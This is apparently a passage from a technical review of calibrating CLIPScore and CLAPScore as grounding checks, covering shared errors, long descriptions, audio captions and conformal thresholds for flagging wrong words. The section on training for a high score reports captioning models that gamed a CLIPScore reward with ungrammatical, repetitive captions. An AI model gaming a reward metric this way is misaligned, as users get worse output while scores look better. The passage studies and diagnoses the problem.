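A grounding model is most useful when it detects what the answering model missed, which is less likely if both models encode the image in the same way. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image encoder. If the encoder loses a detail, LLaVA may get it wrong and CLIP may then fail to detect the error.

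In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for such details by searching two large image collections for pairs that looked clearly different but whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95. They measured the visual difference with DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and kept pairs whose DINOv2 vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.6. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"

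People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The models got credit for a pair of images only if they answered correctly for both, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA-1.5 and the other open models scored below that. Tong and colleagues also sorted the questions into nine kinds, including direction, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP on matching captions to images of each kind. The kinds that were hard for CLIP tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 too, with a correlation above 0.7. The models date from 2023 and newer ones may do much better, but this correlation is still informative.

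The correlation is only suggestive, because it covers just nine kinds of question, with 15 image pairs each in the CLIP test, and some kinds may be hard for any model. It also doesn't show that the two models fail on the same images. Still, it would be risky to assume their errors are independent.

Switching to a larger CLIP does not solve the problem. On counting, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP matched 3 of 15 pairs correctly, and a large SigLIP model matched 6. Tong and colleagues tested ten models, the largest with five billion parameters, and found that scaling up helped with only two of the nine kinds, colour and state.

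Bayes' rule shows how much shared errors can cost. Let $\pi$ be the base rate of correct responses, $a$ the chance that the grounding model accepts a correct response, and $b$ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. After an acceptance, the odds that the response is correct are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

Now suppose that a share $\rho$ of the answering model's errors involve details that both models miss, so that the grounding model accepts them as readily as correct responses. It accepts the remaining errors at a lower rate $b_0$. Then

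$$b = \rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,b_0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{a}{b} \le \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

Suppose 80% of responses are correct, and the grounding model accepts 90% of correct responses ($a$ = 0.9) and, without shared errors, 10% of incorrect ones ($b_0$ = 0.1). An acceptance then multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 9, from 4 to 36, and just under 3% of accepted responses are wrong. If half the errors are shared, the model accepts 50% of incorrect responses ($b$ = 0.5). An acceptance then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and about 12% of accepted responses are wrong.

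When half the errors are shared, acceptance can at most double the odds, so making the grounding model better at catching the other errors hardly helps. A second CLIP-based check has the same limit. If it accepts the shared errors just as readily and makes independent mistakes on the others, two acceptances together multiply the odds by 1.98. A model with a different image encoder could do better by reducing $\rho$, though the two models may still share errors because they learned from similar captions.

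The value of $b$ depends on which model wrote the responses. A developer who measures it on FOIL, or on another model's mistakes, may get a value closer to $b_0$ and trust acceptances too much. Measuring $b$ on labelled responses from the answering model avoids this, because the calibration set then includes the shared errors.

### Selecting and training for a high score

So far the answering model has written its responses without regard to the grounding score, but developers can also use the score to train the model. Hessel and colleagues suggested using CLIPScore as a reward for training captioning models, and Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. They first trained a model on human captions and then adjusted it to produce captions with higher CLIPScores.

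The average CLIPScore rose from 0.758 to 0.860, but CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. The captions were no longer normal sentences, and one caption of an airport ended in "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The fall in CIDEr overstates the damage, because CIDEr also penalises correct details that the human references leave out. In some ways the captions had become more informative, as they contained 20.8% of the words that people had used to describe the backgrounds, up from 11.6%.

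Cho and colleagues then taught CLIP's text encoder to recognise bad grammar, using human captions in which they had repeated, removed or shuffled words, and added a grammar score to the reward. With this change, CLIPScore rose only to 0.793 and CIDEr recovered to 71.0. On 50 images, people preferred these captions 51% of the time and those of a model trained on CIDEr 31% of the time, with the rest ties. A CLIP reward can therefore improve captions, but here it needed a second reward for grammar, which CLIPScore ignored.

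Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, repeated the experiment with CLIPScore and several other measures. Every score went up, and nearly all the captions became repetitive. A model trained on CLIPScore mentioned a dog's rug and white ball, then added "on a rug with a white ball and white ball". They then made a test with five flawed captions and five human ones for each of 5,000 images. A human caption got the highest CLIPScore for 55.2% of the images, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

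When Ma and colleagues retrained CLIP with the flawed captions as negative examples, this figure rose to 96.6%. But the retrained version agreed slightly less with human ratings on Flickr8K-Expert than a version trained only on ordinary captions (56.3 against 57.4), because ordinary captions rarely contain these flaws. A developer who looked only at agreement with human ratings would have chosen the version that was worse at detecting the flaws. The repair may also be incomplete, since further training against the new score could uncover other flaws.

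A curve that converts scores into probabilities may stop being accurate after training. If it was fitted on ordinary captions, it describes how often those captions are correct at a given score. Training produces new kinds of text that score high for reasons other than correctness, and the calibration set contains no examples of them.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. In principle, the curve relating score to correctness can still hold after this selection. If the responses are independent of one another in both score and correctness, a response with a cosine of 0.30 is equally likely to be correct whether or not it scored highest in its group.

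Responses to the same question are usually not independent, though. A model that misreads an image may give the same wrong answer many times in slightly different words. The curve from the previous section was $p = \sigma(40s - 11)$, where correct responses have an average cosine of 0.30 and wrong ones 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.035. If the model writes 16 responses to each question, all right for half the questions and all wrong for the other half, picking the highest-scoring one leaves accuracy at 50%. The highest of 16 scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring wrong response has a cosine of about 0.31, and the curve gives it a 0.81 probability of being correct.

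A developer who uses the score to pick the best of 16 responses can correct the calibration by selecting the calibration data in the same way. This means sampling 16 responses for each prompt, labeling the one with the highest score, and fitting the curve to those labeled responses. A developer who trains a model on the score needs new labels for the trained model's outputs, and has to collect them again if training continues.

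## Fitting similarity scores to judgements of long descriptions and audio captions

Every response in a calibration set needs a label. So far each caption has been labelled either correct or wrong, but longer or vaguer responses are harder to label. A 130-word description may get nineteen details right and one wrong, and an audio caption may mention a helicopter when the recording contains a similar-sounding machine. Researchers have compared similarity scores with several measures of correctness for such texts, and the measure they choose greatly affects how well calibrated a score appears.

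### Why long descriptions get similar scores

*Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image–Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (Gambetti and Han, 2026) mainly uses DOCCI, a set of photographs whose descriptions average about 134 words. CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and SigLIP's reads 64, so an error in the second half of a typical description can't affect the score. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large image-text data set, compared similarity scores with human votes on captions. Because of this limit, it drew no conclusions from CLIP's scores. LongCLIP, which reads 248 tokens, ranked the caption sources much as people did.

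One way around the limit is to score each sentence separately and average the scores. Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) tried this in *VELA* on captions averaging more than 100 words, for which they had collected 32,246 human judgements. People rated relevance (whether the caption contains errors), descriptiveness (how thoroughly it covers the image) and fluency. Averaging lowered CLIPScore's agreement with the relevance ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, from 18.6 to 11.5 on one test set but raised it from 22.5 to 27.5 on the other. Agreement with the descriptiveness ratings fell on both, from 24.5 to −8.6 and from 27.3 to 12.8. A likely reason is that thorough captions contain many sentences about small objects, and those sentences tend to get low scores.

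A longer limit also does not make the scores spread over the full range from 0 to 1. Models like CLIP tend to place image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between an image $x_i$ and its text $y_i$ is $2 - 2\,x_i \cdot y_i$, and the average of these squared distances can't be smaller than $D$. It follows that

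$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \cdot y_i \;\le\; 1 - \frac{D}{2}.$$

Gambetti and Han measured a $D$ of 0.68 for JinaCLIP, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and 1.14 for LongCLIP. If these figures are for vectors of length 1, the average cosine between an image and its matching description is at most 0.66 for JinaCLIP and 0.43 for LongCLIP.

A narrow range of scores is a problem when small errors don't reliably move the score within it. One vector summarises the whole description, so a single wrong detail changes it little. When Gambetti and Han fitted a straight line between JinaCLIP's cosines and human ratings, the full range of ratings corresponded to cosines from about 0.02 to 0.37. On that line, errors that lower a rating from 1 to 0.8 lower the cosine by only 0.07. Differences between images or in wording could easily change the cosine by as much.

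### A curve fitted without human ratings

Gambetti and Han use Platt scaling to convert the cosine into what they call a Congruency Score. In some versions, they also train a linear projection and apply it to the image and text vectors before computing the cosine.

They fitted the curve to matched and mismatched pairs of images and descriptions, not to human ratings, despite the paper's title. The training label was 1 for an image with its own description and 0 for an image with another image's description, and they chose mismatches with high similarity. The output therefore estimates the probability that a description belongs to an image. As with SigLIP, it also depends on the mix of pairs in training. For $n$ matched pairs, they tried between $n^{3/4}$ and $2n$ mismatched ones.

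Gambetti and Han used human ratings only to test the result. Sixty people in the United States rated 25 image-text pairs from DOCCI on a scale from 0 to 100, according to whether the image supported the objects, attributes, positions and counts in the text. Ten pairs were matched, ten were random mismatches, and five were matched pairs in which GPT-4o-mini had altered part of the text. After excluding inattentive raters, Gambetti and Han averaged the remaining ratings for each pair, about 51 per pair, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

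| Score | Correlation with ratings | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Raw JinaCLIP cosine | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Cosine stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Cosine with fitted curve | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Projection and fitted curve (three versions) | 0.65 to 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.20 |

The fitted curve cut the average error by three quarters only by changing the scale. Stretching the 25 cosines so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1 achieved most of that reduction. This stretching works only when the set contains both clear matches and clear mismatches, as this one did.

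The high correlations are weak evidence of how well the scores detect partial mismatches, because 20 of the 25 pairs were easy cases. Suppose people rated the matched descriptions 0.9, the altered ones 0.6 and the random ones 0.05. Scores of 1 for every matched or altered description and 0 for every random one would have a correlation of 0.96 with those ratings, even though they don't distinguish altered descriptions from matched ones.

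The projection nearly closed the modality gap, reducing JinaCLIP's $D$ from 0.68 to between 0.02 and 0.07. But JinaCLIP then ranked the right description first for only 70% to 76% of DOCCI images, down from 79%. Gambetti and Han still see a use for the projection. They fitted a line from each score to the ratings, which for a perfectly calibrated score would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For the fitted curve without a projection, the line was

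$$\text{rating} = -0.21 + 1.38 \times \text{score},$$

so a score of 0.2 corresponds to a rating of about 0.07, and a score of 0.8 to about 0.89. They argue that such an offset puts fixed thresholds in the wrong place, and that two of the three versions with a projection have no statistically significant offset.

This argument is weak. The line gives a rating of 0.55 at a score of 0.55, so a threshold near the middle would hardly be affected. One of the two versions without a significant offset has an intercept of −0.31, further from zero than −0.21, and it misses significance only because its standard error is three times as large. Gambetti and Han call the evidence from 25 pairs exploratory. The simple curve looks like the better choice on these data.

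Even a score that matched the ratings perfectly would not give the probability that a description is correct. A description that is mostly right but has a few wrong details might be rated 0.8, and a score calibrated to the ratings would then also be 0.8. If "correct" means that every statement is true, that description is incorrect. A developer who needs fully correct descriptions has to label a set of descriptions by that standard and fit the curve to those labels.

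### CLAPScore and five measures of correctness

The same problem arises with sound. CLAP is trained on recordings and texts much as CLIP is on images and texts, and CLAPScore is the cosine between its vectors for a recording and a caption. In *Resource-Efficient Reference-Free Evaluation of Audio Captions*, Mahfuz, Guo and Visser (2024) of the chip company Qualcomm tested how well CLAPScore works as a confidence score. They wanted checks that could run on small devices. One serious error they describe is a surveillance system mistaking a woodpecker's pecking for gunshots.

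They trained a small captioning model and ran it on 957 recordings from AudioCaps and 1,045 from Clotho, two standard data sets. They then measured CLAPScore's ECE against five measures of correctness, all of which compare the caption with captions written by people:

| Measure | What it measures | ECE on AudioCaps | ECE on Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A grade from 0 to 1 for how well the caption describes the sound, judging by the human captions | 0.12 | 0.23 |
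| FENSE | Similarity of meaning according to a language model, with a penalty for bad grammar | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| CLAP text similarity | Cosine between CLAP's vectors for the two texts | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| CIDEr | Shared phrases, with more weight on rare ones | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| SPICE | Shared objects, attributes and relations | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The captions and their CLAPScores are the same in every row, so the differences can only come from how correctness is defined. On AudioCaps, the same scores have an ECE of 0.12 under one measure of correctness and 0.55 under another. These measures give grades rather than yes-or-no labels, so ECE here compares the average confidence in each bin with the average grade. Mahfuz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether ECE and the Brier score suit this purpose.

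The ECE against SPICE is high mostly because CLAPScores were higher overall. The Brier score can never be smaller than the square of the ECE, and against SPICE it was 0.31, while 0.55 squared is 0.30. These values are so close that CLAPScore must have exceeded SPICE by a similar amount for nearly every caption. Subtracting 0.55 from every CLAPScore would reduce the Brier score to roughly 0.01. Against GPT-4's grades, the Brier score was 0.08 and the ECE was 0.12, so no constant shift could bring the Brier score below about 0.06. SPICE was the worst match before any shift, but after the best shift for each, CLAPScore would match SPICE better than it matches GPT-4's grades.

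That would not show that CLAPScore predicts SPICE well, because a constant prediction would do as well if SPICE values vary little between captions. Mahfuz and colleagues report no AUROC or correlation between CLAPScore and any of the measures, so their results can't show whether CLAPScore separates good captions from bad ones.

The paper applied temperature scaling only to the probabilities that the captioning model gave to its own words, not to CLAPScore. For the average word probability, scaling roughly halved the Brier score on AudioCaps, from 0.132 to 0.068 averaged over the five measures. The best temperature was high for CIDEr and SPICE but low for CLAP text similarity. The paper therefore doesn't show how well CLAPScore would do after a fitted conversion, and any such conversion would have to be specific to one measure.

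The low ECE against GPT-4's grades also calls for some caution. The prompt gave GPT-4 example captions with scores such as 0.548 and 0.801, which Mahfuz and colleagues had computed from the similarity between text vectors. This may have led GPT-4 to imitate a text-similarity measure. FENSE is also based on text vectors, so its similar result is not fully independent confirmation.

### Sounds that are alike

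CLAPScore tends to be too high when a caption names a similar sound instead of the correct one. Mahfuz and colleagues give the examples of confusing a whirring machine with a flying helicopter, and typing with clattering objects. Because CLAP was trained on sound, its vectors for such texts can be similar even when the texts have very different meanings.

CLAP text similarity is lenient in the same way, and this affects which confidence score looks better calibrated. Under the other four measures of correctness, the captioning model's average word probability had a lower ECE than CLAPScore on both data sets. Under CLAP text similarity the order reversed, with ECEs on AudioCaps of 0.31 for the word probability and 0.18 for CLAPScore. This is a form of the shared-error problem in which the grounding score and the measure used to test it share the error, since both could treat "gunshots" as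 nearly right for a woodpecker.

Mahfuz and colleagues recommend CLAPScore when it would be unfair to expect a model to tell similar sounds apart, and word probabilities when users would not tolerate such confusions. For a security system, it seems more realistic to assume that users would not tolerate them.

### Tests against human ratings

More recent work compares CLAPScore with human ratings directly. Much of it concerns sound that a model generated from a given text, so the possible errors are in the sound. For *RELATE*, Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to rate such pairs of text and sound from 0 to 10. A 5 meant "several minor discrepancies" and an 8 meant "a few minor discrepancies". Listeners also gave separate ratings for whether the sounds in the text were present and whether they came in the right order.

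CLAPScore's rank correlation with the overall ratings was 0.35 for one version of CLAP and 0.18 for another. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) measured about 0.28 for both versions on 2,405 pairs from the same data set, after screening the listeners differently. *CAF-Score* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions, and the best reached 0.46. Some of the disagreement must come from the ratings, since only about four people rated each pair, but a correlation in this range is too low for judging individual responses.

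*AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) also used yes-or-no labels, from the Baton dataset, in which people had accepted or rejected generated sounds. CLAPScore's AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.63, depending on the version of CLAP and the number of sounds in the text. Fitting a curve to such a score can give calibrated probabilities, but they would seldom justify accepting or rejecting a sound. For example, if accepted and rejected sounds are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means that about two thirds of the calibrated probabilities lie between 0.43 and 0.57.

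For captions of existing recordings, the results resemble those for CLIPScore. In *BRACE*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLAPScore picks the better of two captions. The best version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88 when one caption contained a wrong noun, but only 70 on pairs that people had compared for overall quality. CLAPScore often missed background sounds and broken grammar. In an example from Lee and colleagues, "Speaking, typing, breathing." scored 0.329, while the fuller sentence that people preferred scored 0.315.

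Similarity scores are even worse at judging the order of sounds. Kuan and colleagues used pairs of recordings with the same sounds in a different order, and counted a success only if the right caption scored higher for both recordings. Five standard versions of CLAP succeeded in 15% to 22% of cases, compared with 25% for random scores.

*CAF-Score* adds 80% of CLAPScore to 20% of a grade from a language model that can process sound. It describes this as "calibrating" CLAP, but the method doesn't produce probabilities. Combining the two scores raised the best accuracy on the human-judged *BRACE* pairs from 70% to 73%.

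Training on human ratings helps more. Takano and colleagues raised the rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.46 by adjusting CLAP on 1,925 rated pairs. But the gain may depend on which models produced the sounds. Okamoto, Tonami and colleagues (*Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models*, 2026) trained a different predictor on ratings of sounds from four generators and tested it on sounds from four others. Their data came from the XACLE Challenge, a competition in which four listeners rated each pair from 0 to 10 (*SPO-CLAPScore*, 2026). The rank correlation was 0.34 on new sounds from the first four generators and 0.14 on sounds from the other four. When they swapped the two groups, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.21.

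In the first of these tests, the predictor's correlation with the ratings fell by more than half on the unfamiliar generators, but its mean squared error was slightly lower, at 5.87 compared with 5.93 on the familiar ones. A developer who switches to a new generator and checks only the mean squared error on newly labelled examples could miss this drop in correlation. Computing the rank correlation on the same examples would reveal it without any more labelling.

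## Flagging wrong words in captions at a chosen error rate

A single similarity score for a whole caption doesn't show which word is wrong, and an arbitrary threshold for flagging words gives no control over how many flags are false. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) worked on both problems in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*. They hide parts of the caption and the image from CLIP and flag words whose absence raises the CLIPScore. They use labelled captions to set the flagging threshold so that a chosen error rate stays below a target.

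### Scoring words by hiding them

The method needs no retraining. It hides a random share of the image patches from CLIP's image encoder and a random share of the caption's content words (nouns, names, numbers, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from the text encoder. With $I$ versions of the image and $T$ versions of the caption, it produces $I \times T$ CLIPScores for each image-caption pair.

Let $c$ be the full caption, $c_t$ the version without the set of words $W_t$, and $x_i$ the image without some of its patches. The effect of hiding $W_t$ is the average change in CLIPScore over the images:

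$$v_t = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\bigl[\text{CLIPScore}(c_t, x_i) - \text{CLIPScore}(c, x_i)\bigr]$$

A word's error score comes from averaging $v_t$ over all the versions that hide the word:

$$V_j = \frac{1}{|\{t : j \in W_t\}|}\sum_{t \,:\, j \in W_t} v_t, \qquad f_j = \sigma(V_j)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ preserves the order of the scores. Because a caption may contain several wrong words or none, the method flags every word with $f_j > \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold, instead of always picking the word with the highest score.

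As an invented example, take a photograph of a brown dog chasing a ball, with the caption "A brown cat chases a ball". The caption has four content words, and we hide two at a time:

| Hidden words | Change in CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| brown, cat | +0.04 |
| brown, chases | −0.03 |
| brown, ball | −0.07 |
| cat, chases | +0.05 |
| cat, ball | +0.01 |
| chases, ball | −0.06 |

Three of these versions hide "cat", so its average is (0.04 + 0.05 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.033, and $f$ = 0.508. The other words get 0.497 ("chases"), 0.495 ("brown") and 0.490 ("ball"). All four values are close to 0.5 because CLIPScore changes so little, and none is the probability that its word is wrong. A threshold of 0.5 flags only "cat", but lowering it to 0.496 also flags "chases", which is a false alarm.

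The method never hides prepositions, so it can't flag them. If a caption reads "a cup under a table" but the cup is on the table, "under" gets no score. This adds to the trouble CLIP already has with relations.

### Two error rates

Gomes and colleagues use two error rates. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged words that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of correct words that the method flags. At the example's threshold of 0.496, the method flags two words, one of which is correct, so the false discovery rate for this caption is 1/2. That word is one of three correct content words, so the false positive rate is 1/3.

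Neither rate counts missed errors. A threshold so high that it flags nothing has no false alarms and meets any target.

### The upper confidence bound

For each candidate threshold $\lambda$, a developer can average the chosen error rate over $n$ calibration captions. This average, $\hat R(\lambda)$, may be lower than the true rate $R(\lambda)$ by chance, so a developer who wants a true rate of at most 30% should not accept a threshold that only just reaches 30% on the calibration set.

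Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, add a safety margin. In its simplest form, the resulting upper confidence bound is

$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda) = \hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For any one threshold, the true rate is below this bound with probability at least $1-\delta$. The rule then picks the lowest threshold such that the bound is at most the target $\alpha$ at that threshold and every higher one.

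With 955 calibration captions and $\delta$ = 0.1, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so a target of 30% requires a measured rate of at most 26.5%. With about 39,500 captions, the margin is 0.5 points. Gomes and colleagues used a somewhat tighter bound and don't report their value of $\delta$. Their thresholds had a measured rate of 27.0% for a 30% target on the smaller calibration set, and 19.6% for a 20% target on the larger one.

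The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. If 100 developers each collected their own calibration set, then with $\delta$ = 0.1 at least 90 of them, on average, would get a threshold that meets the target on future captions of the same kind. As with split conformal prediction, the error rate is only an average, here over captions.

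The name "conformal risk control" usually refers to a different guarantee, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). That method generalises split conformal prediction to other kinds of error, and keeps the error rate below $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets. It needs a much smaller margin than the bound Gomes and colleagues used. With 955 captions and a 30% target, a measured rate of 29.9% is low enough. But because the guarantee holds only on average, individual developers may exceed the target quite often. The bound Gomes and colleagues used is better for someone who will calibrate only once.

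### When a stricter threshold makes the rate worse

Bates and colleagues prove their guarantee for error rates that never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. The false positive rate meets this condition because a higher threshold never flags more words, but the false discovery rate can rise with the threshold. Suppose a caption has two flagged words, a correct one with a score of 0.510 and a wrong one with a score of 0.505. Raising the threshold to 0.507 removes the flag from the wrong word, so the caption's false discovery rate rises from 1/2 to 1.

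The rule still works if the developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance. It starts at the highest threshold and moves down until the bound first exceeds the target. It can end at a threshold that violates the target only if the bound does not exceed the target at the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend this step-by-step testing for the false discovery rate, which they call "nearly monotone".

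The guarantee that holds on average is more fragile, because it can fail badly when the error rate doesn't fall steadily as the threshold changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such cases, but the bound is looser if removing one calibration example can move the threshold a lot.

### Results on replaced nouns

The first tests used FOIL (called FOIL-it in the paper), in which each wrong caption has one replaced noun. Gomes and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate and tried targets from 10% to 50%. With a target of 20% and the smaller of two CLIP models, ViT-B/32, the measured rate on the test captions was 20.2%, and the method located 40% of the wrong words. Raising the target to 50% increased the share of wrong words located only to 49%. With the larger model, ViT-H/14, the method located 51% at the 20% target.

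The paper describes the measured rates as consistently below the targets. This is true on the calibration set, but on the test set all nine rates were above their targets, by 0.02 to 0.27 points. The excess is too small to matter in practice. All nine thresholds came from the same calibration set, so a single chance result may explain all nine excesses, which the guarantee allows.

The thresholds also transferred to nocaps-FOIL, which has a wider range of objects, with measured rates of 18.6% and 19.1% for the two models. The guarantee doesn't cover such a change of data, so this result is encouraging but doesn't ensure that the thresholds will work on other data sets.

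The false discovery rate here is an average over captions, and a caption without any flags presumably counts as zero. A rate of 20% therefore need not mean that 80% of the flagged words are wrong. If half of all captions have no flags, an overall average of 20% means an average of 40% among the captions with flags.

The gap appears to be large on FOIL. Half of the captions contain a wrong noun, and at the 20% target the smaller model flagged that noun in 42% of those captions, or 21% of all captions. If the false discovery rate comes mainly from captions where every flag is false, those make up almost 20% of all captions. A flagged caption would then have only about an even chance of containing a correctly flagged word. The paper's scores for classifying whole captions also fit this reading better than one in which 80% of all flagged words are actual errors. A developer who wants most flags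 to be right should measure the share of correct flags directly, over all flagged words.

### Why most flags on Rich-HF were false

The second test used Rich-HF, a data set from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). People looked at generated images and marked the words of the prompt that the image did not match. The image is at fault here and not the text, but the grounding model has the same task. Prompts can contain several such words, of any type. For this test, Gomes and colleagues controlled the false positive rate. These are the smaller model's results on the test set, where precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong words that the method flags:

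| Target | Measured false positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1% | 21% | 39% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 31.4% | 31% | 63% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 32% | 69% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 32% | 76% |

At the 30% target, only about 31% of the flagged words were wrong. The false positive rate allows this because it compares false alarms with the number of correct words, which is usually large. If a share $\rho$ of all words is wrong, $r$ is the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

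$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho\, r}{\rho\, r + (1-\rho) f}.$$

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 words are wrong. With the recall and false positive rate from the 30% row, the method flags about 125 of the wrong words and 251 of the 800 correct ones, so its precision is 33%. If only 50 words are wrong, then at the same rates it flags 31 of those and 298 correct ones, and precision falls below 10%. A better captioning model makes fewer errors, so a larger share of the flagged words in its captions would be false alarms, even though the guarantee still held.

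The formula shows why precision can be so low, but it doesn't reproduce the table exactly. It implies that about 5% of words are wrong in the first row and 23% in the last, although both rows use the same test set. The reported figures are probably averages over captions rather than counts over all words. This might also explain why precision was lowest at the strictest target, even though the most suspicious words should be the most likely to be wrong. If a caption without flags counts as zero precision, a strict threshold lowers the average by leaving more captions without flags.

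### Caption length

The measured rate of 31.4% is above the 30% target, even though the same threshold gave only 27.0% on the calibration set. Gomes and colleagues point out that the calibration and test prompts differ in length. The guarantee assumes that both come from the same distribution.

Caption length matters because a single word usually has less influence on CLIP's vector for a long caption. Suppose that hiding a correct word changes the CLIPScore by about −0.04 in short captions and −0.01 in long ones. A threshold that avoids false alarms on long captions has to be above most of the values near −0.01, which makes it too strict for short captions, where it misses errors. A threshold fitted on short captions could be only just above −0.04, and would flag most of the correct words in long ones. Gomes and colleagues describe an effect in the same direction. They add that the method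 can't produce meaningful uncertainty estimates for single-word captions.

A developer could calibrate separately for short and long captions, but this requires more labels. With $\delta$ = 0.1, splitting 955 captions into four equal groups would double the margin from 3.5 to about 7 percentage points. To meet a 10% target, the measured rate in each group would have to be below about 3%.

### Comparison with the gradient method

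The gradient method of Nam and colleagues located 84% of the wrong words on FOIL with its larger model, compared with 51% for masking. The comparison is not quite fair, because the gradient method picked exactly one word in every caption, including the correct ones, with no limit on false alarms. But that can't explain the whole difference. With the smaller models, masking located only 49% even at a target error rate of 50%, while the gradient method located 73%.

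Hiding words also seems to be a weaker signal in itself. Nam and colleagues removed one word at a time from nocaps-FOIL captions and picked the word whose removal raised the score most. This located 57% of the wrong words, compared with 72% for gradients from the same CLIP model. It was also about ten times slower, because CLIP has to process the caption again for each removed word.

On Rich-HF, the two methods and a model trained on the data set's human labels reached nearly the same F1 score in different ways:

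| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (ViT-H/14) | 32% | 64% | 42.7% |
| Gradients (ViT-H/14) | 37% | 52% | 42.7% |
| Model trained on Rich-HF | 63% | 33% | 43.3% |

Gomes and colleagues report that masking beat the trained model on F1, but the 33.0% their table lists as that model's F1 is its recall. They also chose the 30% target for this comparison, although the 20% target did best on the calibration set. The trained model looks like the best of the three when flags need to be reliable, while masking finds the most errors for a reviewer who can tolerate two false alarms for each real error.

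The gradient method also needs a threshold when a caption can have any number of errors. Nam and colleagues set theirs by searching on development data. On Rich-HF, one setting gave 49% precision and 23% recall, and another gave 37% precision and 52% recall. Gomes and colleagues note that their calibration works with any word-level score. Applying it to gradient scores seems more promising than either approach alone, because it would combine the more accurate method with a stated error rate.

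### Intervals around CLIPScore

Gomes and colleagues also use the $I \times T$ scores to estimate the uncertainty of a caption's CLIPScore. If hiding a few words or patches changes the score a lot, the score may be less trustworthy. They compute the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores, multiply $s$ by a factor $k$, and fit a bell curve cut off at the ends of CLIPScore's range, 0 and 2.5. The mean $\hat m$ and standard deviation $\hat s$ of this curve become the new score and its uncertainty.

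An ordinary confidence interval would contain the human rating with a stated probability. These intervals don't promise that, because CLIPScore is not on the same scale as human ratings. The aim is only that $\hat s$ should be larger where the score is further from the human rating $y$. They measure this with the correlation

$$r = \text{corr}\bigl(|\hat m - y|,\; \hat s\bigr)$$

and look for a factor $k$ that makes it higher than it is at $k$ = 1. For this they adapt a procedure by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, which treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. Each factor gets a p-value for the hypothesis that it is no improvement, with a correction for testing many factors, and they keep the one with the lowest p-value.

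The formal guarantee is doubtful here. The bound behind the p-values applies to an average of separate losses, one per caption, and a correlation is not such an average. The results on new data are therefore better evidence than the p-values. After calibration on one data set of rated captions, VICR, the correlations (multiplied by 100) changed as follows:

| Test set | Smaller model | Larger model |
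|---|---|---|
| VICR | 22.1 → 36.4 | 42.6 → 49.6 |
| Polaris | 38.1 → 44.1 | 60.2 → 70.1 |
| Flickr8K-Expert (EX-8K) | 2.8 → 13.4 | 24.0 → 23.1 |
| Composite | 18.3 → 26.1 | 18.3 → 27.1 |

The correlation rose in seven of the eight tests and fell slightly for the larger model on EX-8K. Agreement between the scores and human ratings fell in all eight, by 0.3 to 1.6 points of Kendall's tau.

This small loss may be connected to the gain. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor would not change the correlation, so $k$ affects it only because of the cut-off. For example, two captions might both have a mean score of 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. With $k$ = 10, cutting off the part of the curve below zero raises the first mean to 0.71 and the second to 0.78. If both human ratings are below 0.70, the more uncertain score's error grows more. The correlation between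 uncertainty and error can then rise partly because calibration has made the uncertain scores worse. Reporting the correlation between $\hat s$ and the error of the original score $m$ would show how much of the improvement remains without this effect.

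## Combining a grounding score with agreement among repeated answers

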